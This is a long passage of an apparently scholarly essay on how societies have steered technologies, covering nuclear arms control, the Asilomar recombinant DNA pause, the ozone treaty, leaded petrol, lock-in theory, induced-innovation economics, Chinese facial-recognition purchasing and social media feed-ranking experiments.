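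The Soviet Union wanted the opposite order, with the weapons banned and destroyed first and controls introduced afterwards. Each side was asking the other to take the first risk. Soviet leaders also did not want to admit foreign inspectors or give up their veto, and Stalin had already ordered a crash programme to build a bomb. In December 1946 the UN's atomic commission approved the plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but it went no further. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

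Governments settled for less. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and checks that countries do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's records with the uranium and plutonium in its plants. Under the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, which took effect in 1970, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to accept IAEA inspections. In return, they could have civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that already had nuclear weapons promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

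In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but nine have them today. The Non-Proliferation Treaty deserves some of the credit, though it is hard to say how much. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less need for a bomb, and American pressure stopped weapons programmes in Taiwan and South Korea. Inspection was at least practical because a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium, which are hard to make and can be measured.

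India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty, and India's first test, in 1974, used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. North Korea joined, then announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The superpowers kept building warheads until the world had about 70,000 in the mid-1980s. International control did far more to slow the spread of nuclear weapons to new countries than to restrain the countries that already had them.

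In nuclear power, by contrast, the licensing system existed before the first commercial plant, because an American law of 1954 let private companies own reactors only under licence. But the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the industry as well as regulate it, and Congress did not separate the two jobs until 1974. Early licensing did not stop most countries from settling on one family of reactors, a well-known case of lock-in. It also did not prevent accidents such as the one in 1979 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, where a reactor partly melted down but released little radiation.

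### Genetic engineering

In 1973 biologists learned to cut a gene out of one organism and make it work in another. Some of them soon worried that a gene from a tumour virus might spread from the laboratory into people, because the usual host was *E. coli*, a bacterium that also lives in the human gut.

In July 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins. The other would put DNA from animal viruses into bacteria. The letter had no legal force, but as far as anyone knows, researchers complied.

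About 140 scientists, along with some lawyers and journalists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide how to resume genetic engineering experiments. They agreed to match the precautions to the estimated risk of each experiment. Low-risk work could go ahead on an ordinary laboratory bench, while riskier work needed sealed rooms and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside. They left the most dangerous experiments off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, turned these recommendations into detailed guidelines in June 1976. A researcher who broke them could lose government funding. The NIH relaxed the rules as researchers gained experience and the feared accidents did not happen, and the first genetically engineered medicine, human insulin, went on sale in 1982.

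This is the best historical example of rules that came before a technology was widely used, and it resembles the checkpoints some people propose for AI. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* credits Asilomar with helping to keep research from running ahead of safety, but adds that commercial rivals seldom hold back as scientific ones can. The dates support that caution, since Genentech, which developed the insulin, was founded in April 1976, nearly two years after Berg's letter. Most of the people Berg needed to persuade worked in universities, knew one another and depended on the same few funding agencies. The guidelines did not bind private companies, although most said they would follow them. Congress considered several bills that would have covered everyone, but passed none of them.

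The pause showed that scientists can stop and restart their work, but it is uncertain how much harm it averted, because most biologists came to believe that the original fears were exaggerated. The pause also did not reach secret military laboratories. The Soviet Union had signed a treaty against biological weapons in 1972, but the treaty had no inspectors, and Soviet scientists went on to use genetic engineering in a large weapons programme.

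### The ozone layer

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, suited industry well because they were nonflammable and nontoxic, and manufacturers put them in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs would drift into the upper atmosphere, break down and destroy the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light.

The United States banned CFCs in most spray cans in 1978, a fairly easy step because other propellants were available. Production for other uses kept growing. In May 1985 scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that each spring the ozone over their station was falling far below its old level, a loss soon known publicly as the ozone hole. In September 1987 diplomats in Montreal agreed to halve CFC production in rich countries by the end of the century, even though scientists had not yet confirmed that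 CFCs caused the hole. Later agreements turned the cut into a full phase-out. Poorer countries received extra time and, from 1990, money to switch.

Industry's role is the most disputed part of this story. Falkner (2005) recounts in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* how chemical companies first opposed an international agreement and then supported one. DuPont, the largest producer, had about a quarter of the world market. Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site, emphasises that DuPont identified a CFC replacement, HFC-134a, in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. Maxwell and Briscoe argue in *There's money in the air* that CFCs were becoming less profitable and that a treaty offered DuPont and a few others a better market. On this account, the agreement was easy because the companies that had to change expected to gain.

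In *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (2021), the economist Eugenie Dugoua tested the idea that the substitutes were ready. Because chemical research might have been growing anyway, Dugoua compared 14 possible substitutes with other industrial chemicals that had similar uses but no connection with ozone. Dugoua found that after the treaty, patents on the substitutes rose by 400 percent relative to the other chemicals, and scientific articles by 500 percent. According to a summary of the research, the treaty prompted almost all of the science and innovation on CFC substitutes.

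The two accounts can be reconciled, because a company that knows of a suitable molecule still has to find a cheap way to make it, test whether it is toxic and develop lubricants that work with it before selling it. DuPont cut back its research in the early 1980s, when regulation looked unlikely, and returned to it when regulation became a threat again. The treaty was easier to reach because a handful of companies had a promising molecule, and it then gave them a reason to finish developing it.

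The same treaty covers methyl bromide, an ozone-destroying chemical that farmers used to kill pests in soil. Its producers and American growers had no profitable replacement of their own, experts disagreed about the alternatives, and the United States pressed for exemptions. Enforcement has not been perfect for CFCs either. *The atmosphere is not following protocol*, in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, describes how American researchers found in 2018 that the concentration of one CFC was falling more slowly than expected. Other scientists traced much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell again within about two years. Researchers could detect the new emissions because anyone with the right instruments can measure the gas in the air.

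### Leaded petrol

Few producers and an available substitute were not enough to make leaded petrol disappear in the 1920s. Thomas Midgley, a General Motors engineer who later led the team that introduced CFCs as refrigerants, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. Midgley knew that alcohol also worked, but any distiller could make it, while General Motors could control the lead additive through patents. General Motors set up the Ethyl Corporation with Standard Oil of New Jersey to sell the additive, and DuPont manufactured much of it.

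In October 1924 five workers at a refinery in New Jersey died after breathing the additive, some of them in violent delirium. Newspapers covered the deaths widely, several cities and states banned the fuel, and the company suspended sales, so a policy window was clearly open. Yandell Henderson, a physiologist at Yale, warned that lead poisoning would develop so gradually that almost everyone would be using leaded petrol before the public noticed. He was describing what was later called the Collingridge dilemma, 55 years before Collingridge's book.

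The Surgeon General appointed a committee, which studied garage workers and drivers for a few months. It reported in 1926 that it saw no good reason for a ban but wanted the government to keep studying the long-term effects. The government left that research largely to scientists paid by the industry, and sales resumed.

Carmakers needed catalytic converters to meet new limits on smog, and lead ruins them. Partly for that reason, the United States finally began to remove lead from petrol, requiring larger stations to offer an unleaded grade from July 1974. Separate rules then reduced lead for health reasons. Between 1976 and 1980 the average amount of lead in Americans' blood fell by more than a third. The last country to stop selling leaded petrol for cars was Algeria, in 2021.

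DuPont was involved with both leaded gasoline and CFCs. In the 1920s, the profits came from the dangerous lead additive, and anyone could use the alternative. In the 1980s, DuPont had patents on a replacement for CFCs. Who owns the substitute may therefore matter as much as whether one exists.

### Comparing the cases

In the table, the enforced rule is the first rule officials applied to the central harm, and the lag is measured from the date in the second column.

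| Case | Harm known | First rule | Enforced rule | Lag | Number of actors | Substitute available | Depth of reform |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicines (US) | 1879, first broad bill | 1906, labels | 1938, proof of safety | 59 years | Many manufacturers | Often, as with sulfanilamide tablets | Targeted rule, stronger public body |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | 1957, IAEA checks | 1970, treaty | 25 years, and only partly effective | One country in 1945, five by 1964 | None with the same military power | New public body; system reform failed in 1946 |
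| Genetic engineering (US) | Suspected in 1973, never confirmed | 1974, voluntary pause | 1976, NIH guidelines | 3 years | A small group of laboratories | Yes, weakened bacteria | Targeted rule |
| Ozone layer | 1974 | 1978, US spray cans | 1989, treaty in force | 15 years | A few large producers | Identified but not ready for sale | Targeted rule by treaty, later a fund |
| Leaded petrol (US) | 1924 | 1926, voluntary limit | 1974, unleaded pumps | 50 years | One dominant seller | Yes, but with no strong backer | Targeted rule |

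These lags depend heavily on the starting date, so I would not average the column. The drug law took about nine months if counted from the first elixir deaths. Five cases cannot show which factor mattered most, but they do rule out some simple explanations. Having few actors did not make lead easy to control, and the case with the shortest lag had no known victims. None of the successes required reforming the system first, although politics often helped. The election of Franklin Roosevelt, for example, gave the FDA a president willing to listen.

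Like the steamboats and cotton mills, this sample is also biased towards remembered successes. A fair test would start with all the serious warnings made in a given year and follow each one, including those that nobody acted on. The list would include asbestos, which Britain did not ban completely until 1999, although British factory inspectors had described the harm from its dust in 1898. It would also include false alarms, which could make early action look wasteful. The European Environment Agency reviewed 88 supposed false alarms in 2013 and judged only four to be genuine, though the agency favours precaution and may have been reluctant to call a warning false.

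### Changing a part and changing a system

Kingdon and Birkland explain when legislators act. The Dutch researcher Frank Geels studied a slower process, how a new technology replaces an old one and the habits around it. His account has three levels. New technologies begin in niches, small protected markets where they can survive while still expensive or unreliable. The regime is the established way of doing things, including engineers' routines, regulations and customers' expectations. The landscape consists of wars, recessions, cultural change and other outside pressures that no company controls. A transition happens when outside pressure weakens the regime while a niche technology is ready to take over.

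Geels and Schot (2007), in *Typology of sociotechnical transition pathways*, argue that if pressure for change comes before an alternative is ready, established companies adjust a little and the opportunity may pass. Their signs that an alternative is ready include a settled design, powerful supporters, improving prices and more than 5 percent of the market. This fits leaded petrol well. In 1924 alcohol, an alternative to lead, had no powerful supporter, but by 1974 carmakers themselves needed unleaded fuel. CFCs fit differently, because replacing the gas in a refrigerator left the refrigerator, the shops and the kitchens as they were, so it was hardly a transition by Geels and Schot's definition.

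Wesche and Hendriks (2026) give a fuller example, German electricity, in *Part I* of a textbook on sustainability transitions. The Chernobyl accident of 1986 turned many Germans against nuclear power and encouraged some of them to build wind turbines. In 1990 parliament passed a law that made utilities buy renewable electricity at 90 percent of the retail price, partly because the government was busy with reunification and expected little from the law. Renewables grew from 3.6 percent of electricity in 1990 to 44.6 percent in 2022. The textbook also reports that the innovations now spreading fastest mostly fit into existing systems, as solar panels and electric cars do, while deeper changes such as car sharing have stayed small.

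The distinction between changing a part and changing a whole system helps explain why these cases moved at different speeds, although critics complain that a "regime" can be almost any size. Switching from coal to gas, for example, transforms a power station but is a minor adjustment for the whole electricity system. Geels and Schot's account of Dutch sewers shows how slow system change can be. Doctors linked filthy streets to disease in the 1850s, but city governments wanted low taxes for the middle-class minority who could vote. Crowded slums, germ theory, a new ideal of cleanliness and a wider electorate eventually changed their minds. The Hague began building sewers in 1893, and Amsterdam followed in 1914.

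## 1932 to 2023: how scholars explained and measured what steers technology

Geels explained how a new technology replaces an established one, but said less about why inventors were working on that particular alternative. Economists first looked to prices for an explanation. In *The Theory of Wages* (1932), the British economist John Hicks argued that when something firms need becomes more expensive, inventors look for ways to use less of it. If wages rise and coal stays cheap, they should invent machines that save labour, even if the machines burn more coal. Economists call this induced innovation.

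Historians used Hicks's idea to explain why some countries mechanised first. H. J. Habakkuk argued in 1962 that nineteenth-century Americans invented so many machines because skilled workers were scarce. Robert Allen later argued that Britain industrialised first partly because British workers cost more than workers elsewhere in Europe or in China. Both accounts are plausible but hard to test, because America and Britain differed from their rivals in many other ways.

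Richard Newell, Adam Jaffe and Robert Stavins used old Sears catalogues to record the price, capacity and energy use of air conditioners and gas water heaters sold between 1957 and 1993. When energy prices rose, the models on sale became more efficient, and there was some evidence that efficiency standards had the same effect on room air conditioners. Acemoglu, who reviews this work, notes that the overall amount of technical progress did not change significantly. Higher energy prices therefore seem to have influenced what engineers improved more than the total amount of progress.

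In 1960, the economist W. E. G. Salter identified a weak point in Hicks's theory. A firm wants to cut its total costs, so it should welcome any saving, not just a saving on the item that has gone up in price. Economists in the 1960s tried to repair the theory, but they had to assume a rule for how inventors choose, and their results depended heavily on that rule.

### Politics in the design of machines

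Prices alone don't determine which design engineers choose, because several may do the job at a similar cost. Around 1980, historians and sociologists used this point to argue against technological determinism, the belief that technology develops along its own path and society has to adapt.

In his 1980 essay *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, the political theorist Langdon Winner described how managers at Cyrus McCormick's reaper factory in Chicago installed costly moulding machines in the 1880s that unskilled men could run. The castings were worse and cost more, and the company abandoned the machines after about three years. By then it had broken the moulders' union. Winner's better-known example is weaker. He wrote that the planner Robert Moses built low bridges over Long Island's parkways to keep out buses, and with them poor and Black New Yorkers. The sociologist Bernward Joerges replied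 in 1999 that the parkways banned buses anyway.

Winner also argued that some technologies require particular political arrangements. Any country with an atomic bomb, however democratic, has to keep it under a strict chain of command. If he is right, technology also shapes society, and a society that builds a dangerous technology may have to change its institutions to suit it.

After the Second World War, engineers had two ways to automate machine tools, which cut metal parts. With record-playback, a skilled machinist made the first part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, which it then repeated. With numerical control, a programmer in an office wrote the instructions as numbers. The historian David Noble argued in *Forces of Production* (1984) that managers preferred numerical control because it took decisions away from machinists. The US Air Force paid for much of the development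 of numerical control and then for more than 100 numerically controlled machines in its suppliers' factories.

Noble's critics rightly point out that numerical control could cut complicated aircraft parts that no machinist could make by hand. This explains the Air Force's interest, but it is a less convincing reason to neglect record-playback for ordinary work, where that method might have been cheaper and simpler. Managers also found that they still needed skilled people beside the machines, so the design gave them less control than they had hoped.

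By 1985, when Donald MacKenzie and Judy Wajcman published the collection *The Social Shaping of Technology*, this approach had a name and a growing number of case studies. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker, for example, studied the bicycle. Young men liked the high-wheeled models of the 1870s because they were fast and daring, while many women and older riders considered them unsafe. Designers had to decide whose views mattered.

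These authors showed that people had choices where a determinist would see none. They could not say how often politics outweighs cost or performance, because each had picked a case where the choice was easy to see.

### How an early lead becomes permanent

The Collingridge dilemma also dates from 1980. Collingridge used the term "entrenchment" for the difficulty of changing an established technology. Other technologies adjust to it, until changing it means changing them as well. Over the next few years two economists, Paul David and Brian Arthur, explained how a technology could become entrenched even when everyone makes sensible decisions.

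Railways are a simple example. Puffert's *Path Dependence* traces the standard distance between rails, 4 feet 8½ inches, to coal tramways near Newcastle. George Stephenson had worked with that width and kept it for his railways. Most engineers would have preferred something wider, but more than half of the world's railways now use Stephenson's gauge. It outlasted all of his equipment because new trains and track had to fit those already in use.

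David's famous 1985 case was the QWERTY keyboard. Its layout helped keep an early typewriter's keys from jamming, a problem that soon disappeared. In David's account, typing schools happened to teach touch-typing on QWERTY first. Offices then bought the machines that trained typists could use, and new typists learned the layout that offices had.

Arthur turned this pattern into a model of lock-in, in which each adoption of a technology makes the next more attractive, for instance because manufacturers learn from experience and users benefit from having what other people have. A numerical example in Arthur (1989), *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, shows how a group can end up with the worse technology.

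Suppose technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter, and each adoption raises its value by 0.1. Technology B is worth only 4 at first, but each adoption raises its value by 0.3. The first person compares 10 with 4 and picks A. The second compares 10.1 with 4, because nobody has adopted B yet, and also picks A. By the hundredth adopter, A is worth 19.9 and B is still worth 4.

After 30 adoptions, however, either technology would have yielded 13, and B would have yielded more after that. If everyone had chosen B, the hundredth adopter would have received 33.7, and the first hundred together would have received 1,885, compared with 1,495 from A. But early adopters would have had to accept less so that later ones could receive more, and B's cumulative total would not have matched A's until the sixty-first adopter.

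The same numbers illustrate Collingridge's dilemma, because the subsidy needed to shift people to B grows the longer the government waits. At the start, the government could bring the first 20 people over to B by topping up their payoffs, at a total cost of about 63, and everyone after them would choose B without help. Once 50 people have chosen A, bringing newcomers over to B costs about 207, and after 100 people it costs about 435. A subsidy that is too small has no effect. If the government offers the first adopter of B an extra 5, that person's total payoff is 9, and they still choose A. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, similarly concluded that small subsidies will not revive an excluded technology, while large ones can drive out the dominant one.

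Chance matters more when people have different tastes. In another version of the model, half the adopters initially prefer A and half prefer B, and they arrive in random order. The lead moves back and forth like a running count of coin tosses. If one technology gets far enough ahead, even people who initially preferred the other find it more attractive, and everyone chooses it from then on. Arthur thought something like this had happened to steam cars. Petrol cars gained a small lead between 1896 and 1898, when one or two designs were temporarily better than steam cars, and manufacturers such as Ransom Olds switched to petrol. No one knows whether steam would have turned out better.

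Liebowitz and Margolis, the best-known critics of this theory, accept in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that early choices have lasting effects and that people sometimes regret them. But they doubt that markets often stay with an inferior technology when someone knows of a better one and could profitably arrange a switch. In the numerical example, a company that owned B could sell it below cost to the first 20 customers and recover the money from later ones. This is impossible in the model, where nobody owns either technology.

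Liebowitz and Margolis also attacked the evidence for lock-in. The tests behind the claim that the Dvorak keyboard was far better than QWERTY turned out to be dubious. Other studies put its advantage at between 2 and 6 percent, which would hardly repay the cost of retraining. Home video recorders were another popular example of lock-in, because many people believed Sony's Betamax was better than the VHS machine that defeated it. But Sony had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years, and VHS still overtook Betamax within months of going on sale there in 1977. They attribute this to VHS's larger cassette, which could hold a whole film when the first Betamax tapes lasted an hour.

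Puffert replies that the argument depends too much on foresight. Nobody had a table of payoffs for railways in the 1820s, and a technology may win before anyone knows how good the alternatives could become. If no investor believes in B's future profits, its owner can't raise money against them.

Nuclear power fits this reply well. Most of the world's power reactors use ordinary water to carry heat from the core and to slow the neutrons that keep the reaction going. Cowan writes in *Nuclear Power Reactors* that this light-water design won because of its head start, although experts considered it inferior. The US Navy had developed it for submarines. General Electric and Westinghouse then sold early plants to electricity companies at fixed prices and lost heavily on them. According to the U.S. Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017), buyers ordered most of the existing plants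 before they had real figures for construction and operating costs.

As Liebowitz and Margolis would expect, the owners paid to attract early customers, but they did so for the design they already had. The buyers committed themselves too early to find out whether another design would have been better. That remains uncertain, since Britain's gas-cooled reactors also ran into long delays and high costs.

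Lock-in is hardest to escape when the alternative's main advantage is an externality, because a company that owns a better technology can recover the cost of promoting it only if customers will pay for the benefit. If B were better mainly because it was safer for bystanders, customers would have little reason to pay extra.

### Which inventions pay

Economists mostly agreed by then that markets produce too little research overall. Bryan and Williams, in *Innovation*, trace the usual reasons to a 1962 article by Kenneth Arrow. An invention is expensive to develop and costs almost nothing to copy, it helps other inventors who pay nothing for it, and it may fail. But companies racing to invent the same thing can spend too much. A general subsidy for research does not change its direction. In a series of papers beginning in 1998, Acemoglu set out to explain what determines that direction.

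In his model, a fixed number of scientists work on whichever of two technologies promises more profit. Two forces pull them in opposite directions. The price effect draws them towards scarce goods, which sell for more. After the mid-twentieth century, for example, plant breeders shifted their efforts towards the crops that suffer most from extreme heat. The market-size effect draws scientists towards technologies with more users. When the American Civil War cut off cotton from the South, British mills turned to Indian cotton, which their machines handled badly. Inventors patented many new spinning machines to suit it, but patenting did not surge in weaving or outside textiles.

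In symbols, and leaving everything else constant, the balance between the two technologies follows this rule:

N₂/N₁ is proportional to (L₂/L₁)^((σ − 1)/(1 − δσ))

N₁ and N₂ measure how advanced each technology is, and L₁ and L₂ are the numbers of workers who can use it. The symbol σ measures how easily one group of workers can replace the other. If σ is above 1, the market-size effect is stronger and inventors favour the technology with more users, while the price effect is stronger if σ is below 1. The symbol δ measures how much past progress in a field makes further progress easier.

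The rule works only if δσ is below 1. Above that value, a technology that gets ahead attracts more and more scientists until research on the other stops, which is lock-in occurring in research rather than in purchases. Acemoglu estimated δσ for three areas of technology and got values between 0 and 0.53, which suggests that prices and policies can still redirect research in all of them.

Profit may point scientists in the wrong direction for two reasons that he tried to measure. One is a difference in markups, meaning how far a seller's price exceeds the cost of making one more unit. The other is harm to outsiders. If n is the market's ratio of technology 2 to technology 1, and n* is the best ratio for society, then

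n*/n = [(μ₁/μ₂) × (1 + μ₂)/(1 + μ₁) × (1 − τ₂)/(1 − τ₁)]^(σ/(1 − δσ))

where μ is the markup on each technology and τ is the harm it does to outsiders. An answer of 1 means that the market has the balance right. An answer of 0.5 means that it has twice as much of technology 2, relative to technology 1, as it should. Because of the exponent, a small harm can cause a larger distortion.

Automation shows the effect. Workers who lose their jobs typically take a pay cut of about 15 percent in the next one. From this and from the number of jobs that robots displace, Acemoglu puts the harm from automation at 0.07. With no difference in markups, the bracket equals 0.93, and the exponent of about 2.8 turns that into 0.82. His main estimates for the three areas are:

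| Technology the market favours | Alternative | Source of the distortion | n*/n | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation | Technology that makes workers more productive | Lower pay for displaced workers | 0.82 | 1 percent of consumption |
| Cures | Prevention of disease | Markups of 170 percent on cures and 46 percent on prevention | 0.43 | 6 percent of health care consumption |
| Fossil fuels | Clean energy | Climate damage within the United States | 0.44 | 3 percent of consumption |

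The result for energy depends almost entirely on whose losses are counted. The table counts only damage to Americans, about $26 per tonne of carbon dioxide. With the worldwide figure of $185, the best ratio falls almost to zero, so society should stop nearly all research on fossil-fuel technology. Anyone making an estimate for AI would also have to decide whether to count harm abroad.

Acemoglu rightly asks readers to treat these numbers with "ample caution". He had no detailed data on research into prevention and cures, so he used articles on 279 diseases to estimate how medical research responds to need. For energy, he relied on patents for cars. Comparing health technologies by the healthy years of life they add per dollar, instead of by markups, raised the ratio to 0.58 but tripled the estimated loss to 18 percent, so the direction of the errors seems more reliable than their size.

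He also left out factors he considered important but could not measure, including fashion among researchers. He thinks AI scientists have put too much effort into matching human abilities and too little into tools that help people work, partly because matching humans brings more prestige. He and Simon Johnson emphasize this more in *Power and Progress*. If they are right, changing prices alone would not fully correct the direction of AI.

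### Tests with drugs, vaccines, cars and cancer trials

To test whether profit steers research, economists need a change in profits that scientists did not cause. In a 2004 paper, Acemoglu and Joshua Linn used the ageing of the American baby boomers. Different age groups buy different medicines, so as this large generation got older, the market for each type of drug grew and shrank independently of scientific progress. Acemoglu and Linn estimated that a 1 percent larger market led to about 4 percent more new non-generic drugs of that type. The response is surprisingly strong, but it is in the direction the theory predicts.

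Amy Finkelstein studied how three changes in American policy affected vaccine development. In 1986 Congress protected makers of several childhood vaccines from lawsuits. In 1991 health officials recommended hepatitis B vaccination for all infants, and in 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older people, began to cover flu vaccination in full. Clinical trials of the affected vaccines became about two and a half times as likely. Finkelstein found no matching rise in patents, perhaps because companies already knew enough to make better versions of these vaccines. A promise to buy a product may do more to help companies finish it than to encourage new scientific research.

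Philippe Aghion and four colleagues found that higher fuel prices led car companies to patent more "clean" technology, for electric and hybrid vehicles, and less "dirty" technology, for petrol and diesel engines. They studied car patents from 80 countries. Fuel taxes differ between countries, so companies with different markets faced different fuel prices in the same year. Using the group's data on 3,412 companies from 1986 to 2005, Acemoglu estimated that a 1 percent rise in fuel prices eventually lowers the ratio of dirty to clean technology by 1.9 percent. With ten-year instead of five-year periods, the estimate falls to 1.2 percent and becomes much less certain.

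Aghion and his colleagues also found that companies tended to keep patenting the kinds of technology they had patented before. A tax therefore has to work against companies' accumulated experience, and its effect can fade if prices move the other way. Green patents surged when natural gas was expensive and declined when the American shale boom made it cheap.

In cancer research, the distortion comes from the patent system. A patent usually lasts 20 years from filing, and companies normally file before they test a drug on patients. A trial in people with advanced cancer can finish quickly because many of them do not live long. A trial of a preventive drug may take well over a decade, which leaves the company little time to sell the drug without competition.

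Eric Budish, Benjamin Roin and Heidi Williams (2015) found that companies ran more trials for cancers that patients usually survive for less time. The length of trials seems to explain this better than the sickest patients' greater need for new drugs. For blood cancers, regulators often accept earlier evidence, such as remission, instead of waiting to see who survives, and in those cases companies invested more in treatments for patients with longer to live. The researchers estimated that Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 lost about 890,000 years of life because of the bias against long trials.

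These studies cover different industries and use different methods, and together they are good evidence that incentives affect the direction of technology. They give much less support to the view that the whole system has to change first. Fuel taxes, vaccine recommendations and insurance coverage all redirected research within ordinary market economies, and the ozone treaty redirected it toward substitutes for CFCs. Accepting earlier evidence in cancer trials is also a very modest reform.

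A supporter of the reform-first view could answer that economists can only study changes that governments have made, and governments rarely make radical ones. This is true, so these studies can't show what a different economic order would do. There is also some evidence of a deeper problem, which is that research neglects the needs of poor countries. Medical research responds to the burden of disease in rich countries but not in poor ones. Jacob Moscona and Karthik Sastry estimated that world farm output could be about 58 percent higher if plant breeders focused more on the pests and growing conditions of poorer countries. Public buyers could offset some of this neglect, but its underlying cause is that poor people have little money to spend.

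AI would also be harder to steer with a tax than cars were. A government can tax carbon dioxide because emissions can be measured in tonnes, but nobody has a comparable unit for the risk that an AI system escapes control. Safety is also usually a property of the same model that a company is trying to make more capable, so there may be no separate "clean" product to favour. These studies are about the direction of technological change, whereas much of the worry about AI is about its speed, which Acemoglu later studied with Todd Lensman.

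### Facial recognition in China

The economists who ran these tests mostly took the political system as given. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) asked whether an authoritarian government had influenced AI development and whether AI had helped that government in return.

An MIT study combined records of 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020 with records of nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019, according to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*. After unrest in an area, local bodies such as police departments bought more facial-recognition technology. Places that had bought more of it then had less unrest.

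A simple comparison could mislead, because police might buy cameras just as a wave of protests was ending anyway. The researchers therefore used the weather, which affects how likely people are to protest but has nothing to do with politics. Weather that normally encouraged protest had less effect where the police already had more of the technology.

Beraja and colleagues also found that the companies that won these contracts went on to produce more new products for commercial customers as well as for the government. This goes against the common belief that repression must hold back innovation. A police contract can give a company money and large amounts of data, and software that recognises faces in a crowd is also useful in a shop or an office.

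Of the studies here, this one offers the most support for the claim that political structures shape AI. Chinese officials wanted to prevent protest, and they bought technology that helped them do it. But the study's comparisons are all within China, so they can't show how much of the effect is due to authoritarian rule. Police in democracies buy facial recognition too. The immediate cause was government purchasing, which any government can use for other ends, as the US Air Force did with machine tools and Medicare did with flu vaccines.

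Using government purchasing or taxes to correct the direction of AI assumes that the government wants to correct it, but in this study the government was the customer for the harmful use. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes a cycle in which the technology quells dissent and adds to the country's capacity for innovation. If that cycle continues, each round of purchases makes political reform in such a country harder. That strengthens the argument that the political system matters, but weakens any plan that depends on changing the system before the technology spreads.

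## 1996 to 2026: what competition for attention did to social media and then to AI

Chinese police departments steered facial recognition by paying for it. Most users of Facebook, Instagram and YouTube pay nothing, and advertisers pay for the users' time instead. This is the attention economy, a market in which firms earn money by holding people's attention, usually to sell advertising. Newspapers and television stations have sold attention for generations, but an editor could never see which paragraph made a particular reader stop.

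### From an advertisement to a ranking score

Suppose a free app has a million users who each spend 30 minutes a day on it and see an ad every two minutes. If advertisers pay $5 per thousand ads shown, the app earns $75,000 a day. Its owner could charge more, but advertisers can go elsewhere. It could also show more ads, but users dislike them. Getting users to stay for 33 minutes brings in 10 percent more, and few users complain. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets about 98 percent of its revenue from advertising, according to Advisor Perspectives (2026).

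Managers then need a number that engineers can improve from week to week. Yearly revenue changes too slowly, so they choose clicks, minutes of use or return visits. In A/B testing, engineers give a new version of the app to randomly chosen users and keep it if the number rises.

The order of posts is the most powerful thing a social media company can change. Early social media listed the newest post first. A ranking system instead predicts how likely each user is to like, share or answer each post, multiplies each prediction by a weight, and adds up the results. In the code that Twitter published in 2023, a predicted like had a weight of 0.5 and a predicted reply a weight of 13.5. Counting only likes and replies, a holiday photo that 10 percent of viewers would like and 0.5 percent would answer scores 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.005 × 13.5, or about 0.12. A rude post about a politician that 4 percent would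 like and 2 percent would answer scores 0.29, so it ranks above the photo even though fewer than half as many people would like it.

People who post for a living notice which posts spread and write more like them. This can make the public angrier even if nobody involved wants that and the engineers don't know what the posts are about.

### What ranking does to politics

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) audited Twitter by comparing the tweets its ranking system chose with those a newest-first list would have shown. The system favoured emotional tweets hostile to the other political side, and users said these made them feel worse about that side. Users did not prefer the political tweets it picked, which weakens the usual defence that engagement ranking gives people what they want. Ranking by users'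 stated preferences reduced the anger, but it may have shown people more of what they already agreed with.

The biggest experiments found no sign that angrier feeds made readers angrier. During the 2020 US election, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues moved some consenting Facebook and Instagram users to newest-first feeds for three months (*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, 2023). Those users spent much less time on the apps, so ranking clearly serves the business by keeping people there longer. They saw less uncivil content on Facebook, but more political and untrustworthy content on both apps. Their political knowledge and hostility to the other party did not change significantly.

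*Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports another experiment from that election. Researchers cut content from like-minded sources by about a third for 23,377 Facebook users and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes, including belief in false claims. One likely reason is that political news was only a small fraction of what people saw. Meta cooperated in the 2020 experiments, and other researchers later pointed out that it had temporarily changed its ranking around the election to suppress unreliable news. Its ordinary algorithm might have done worse in the experiments' comparisons.

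A later experiment suggests a different reason for the null results. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues paid 4,965 American users of X, formerly Twitter, to spend about seven weeks on either the ranked feed or the newest-first one, assigned at random. They worked without the company's help and reported the results in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). Among people who had been using the newest-first feed, switching to the ranked feed increased engagement and moved their opinions to the right. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to share Republican policy priorities and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Switching the ranking off for people who already used it did not change their political attitudes.

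The ranked feed had introduced users to conservative activists, whom they kept following after leaving the feed. This looks like a small case of lock-in. If it is typical, the 2020 experiments removed the algorithm after it had already influenced users. But the result depends on about 1,200 people who had chosen a feed that most users ignore, and neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility between parties. The result also does not prove that the pursuit of engagement caused the tilt to the right, since an owner can have other aims. However, an earlier study found a similar tilt in 2016, long before Elon Musk bought the company.

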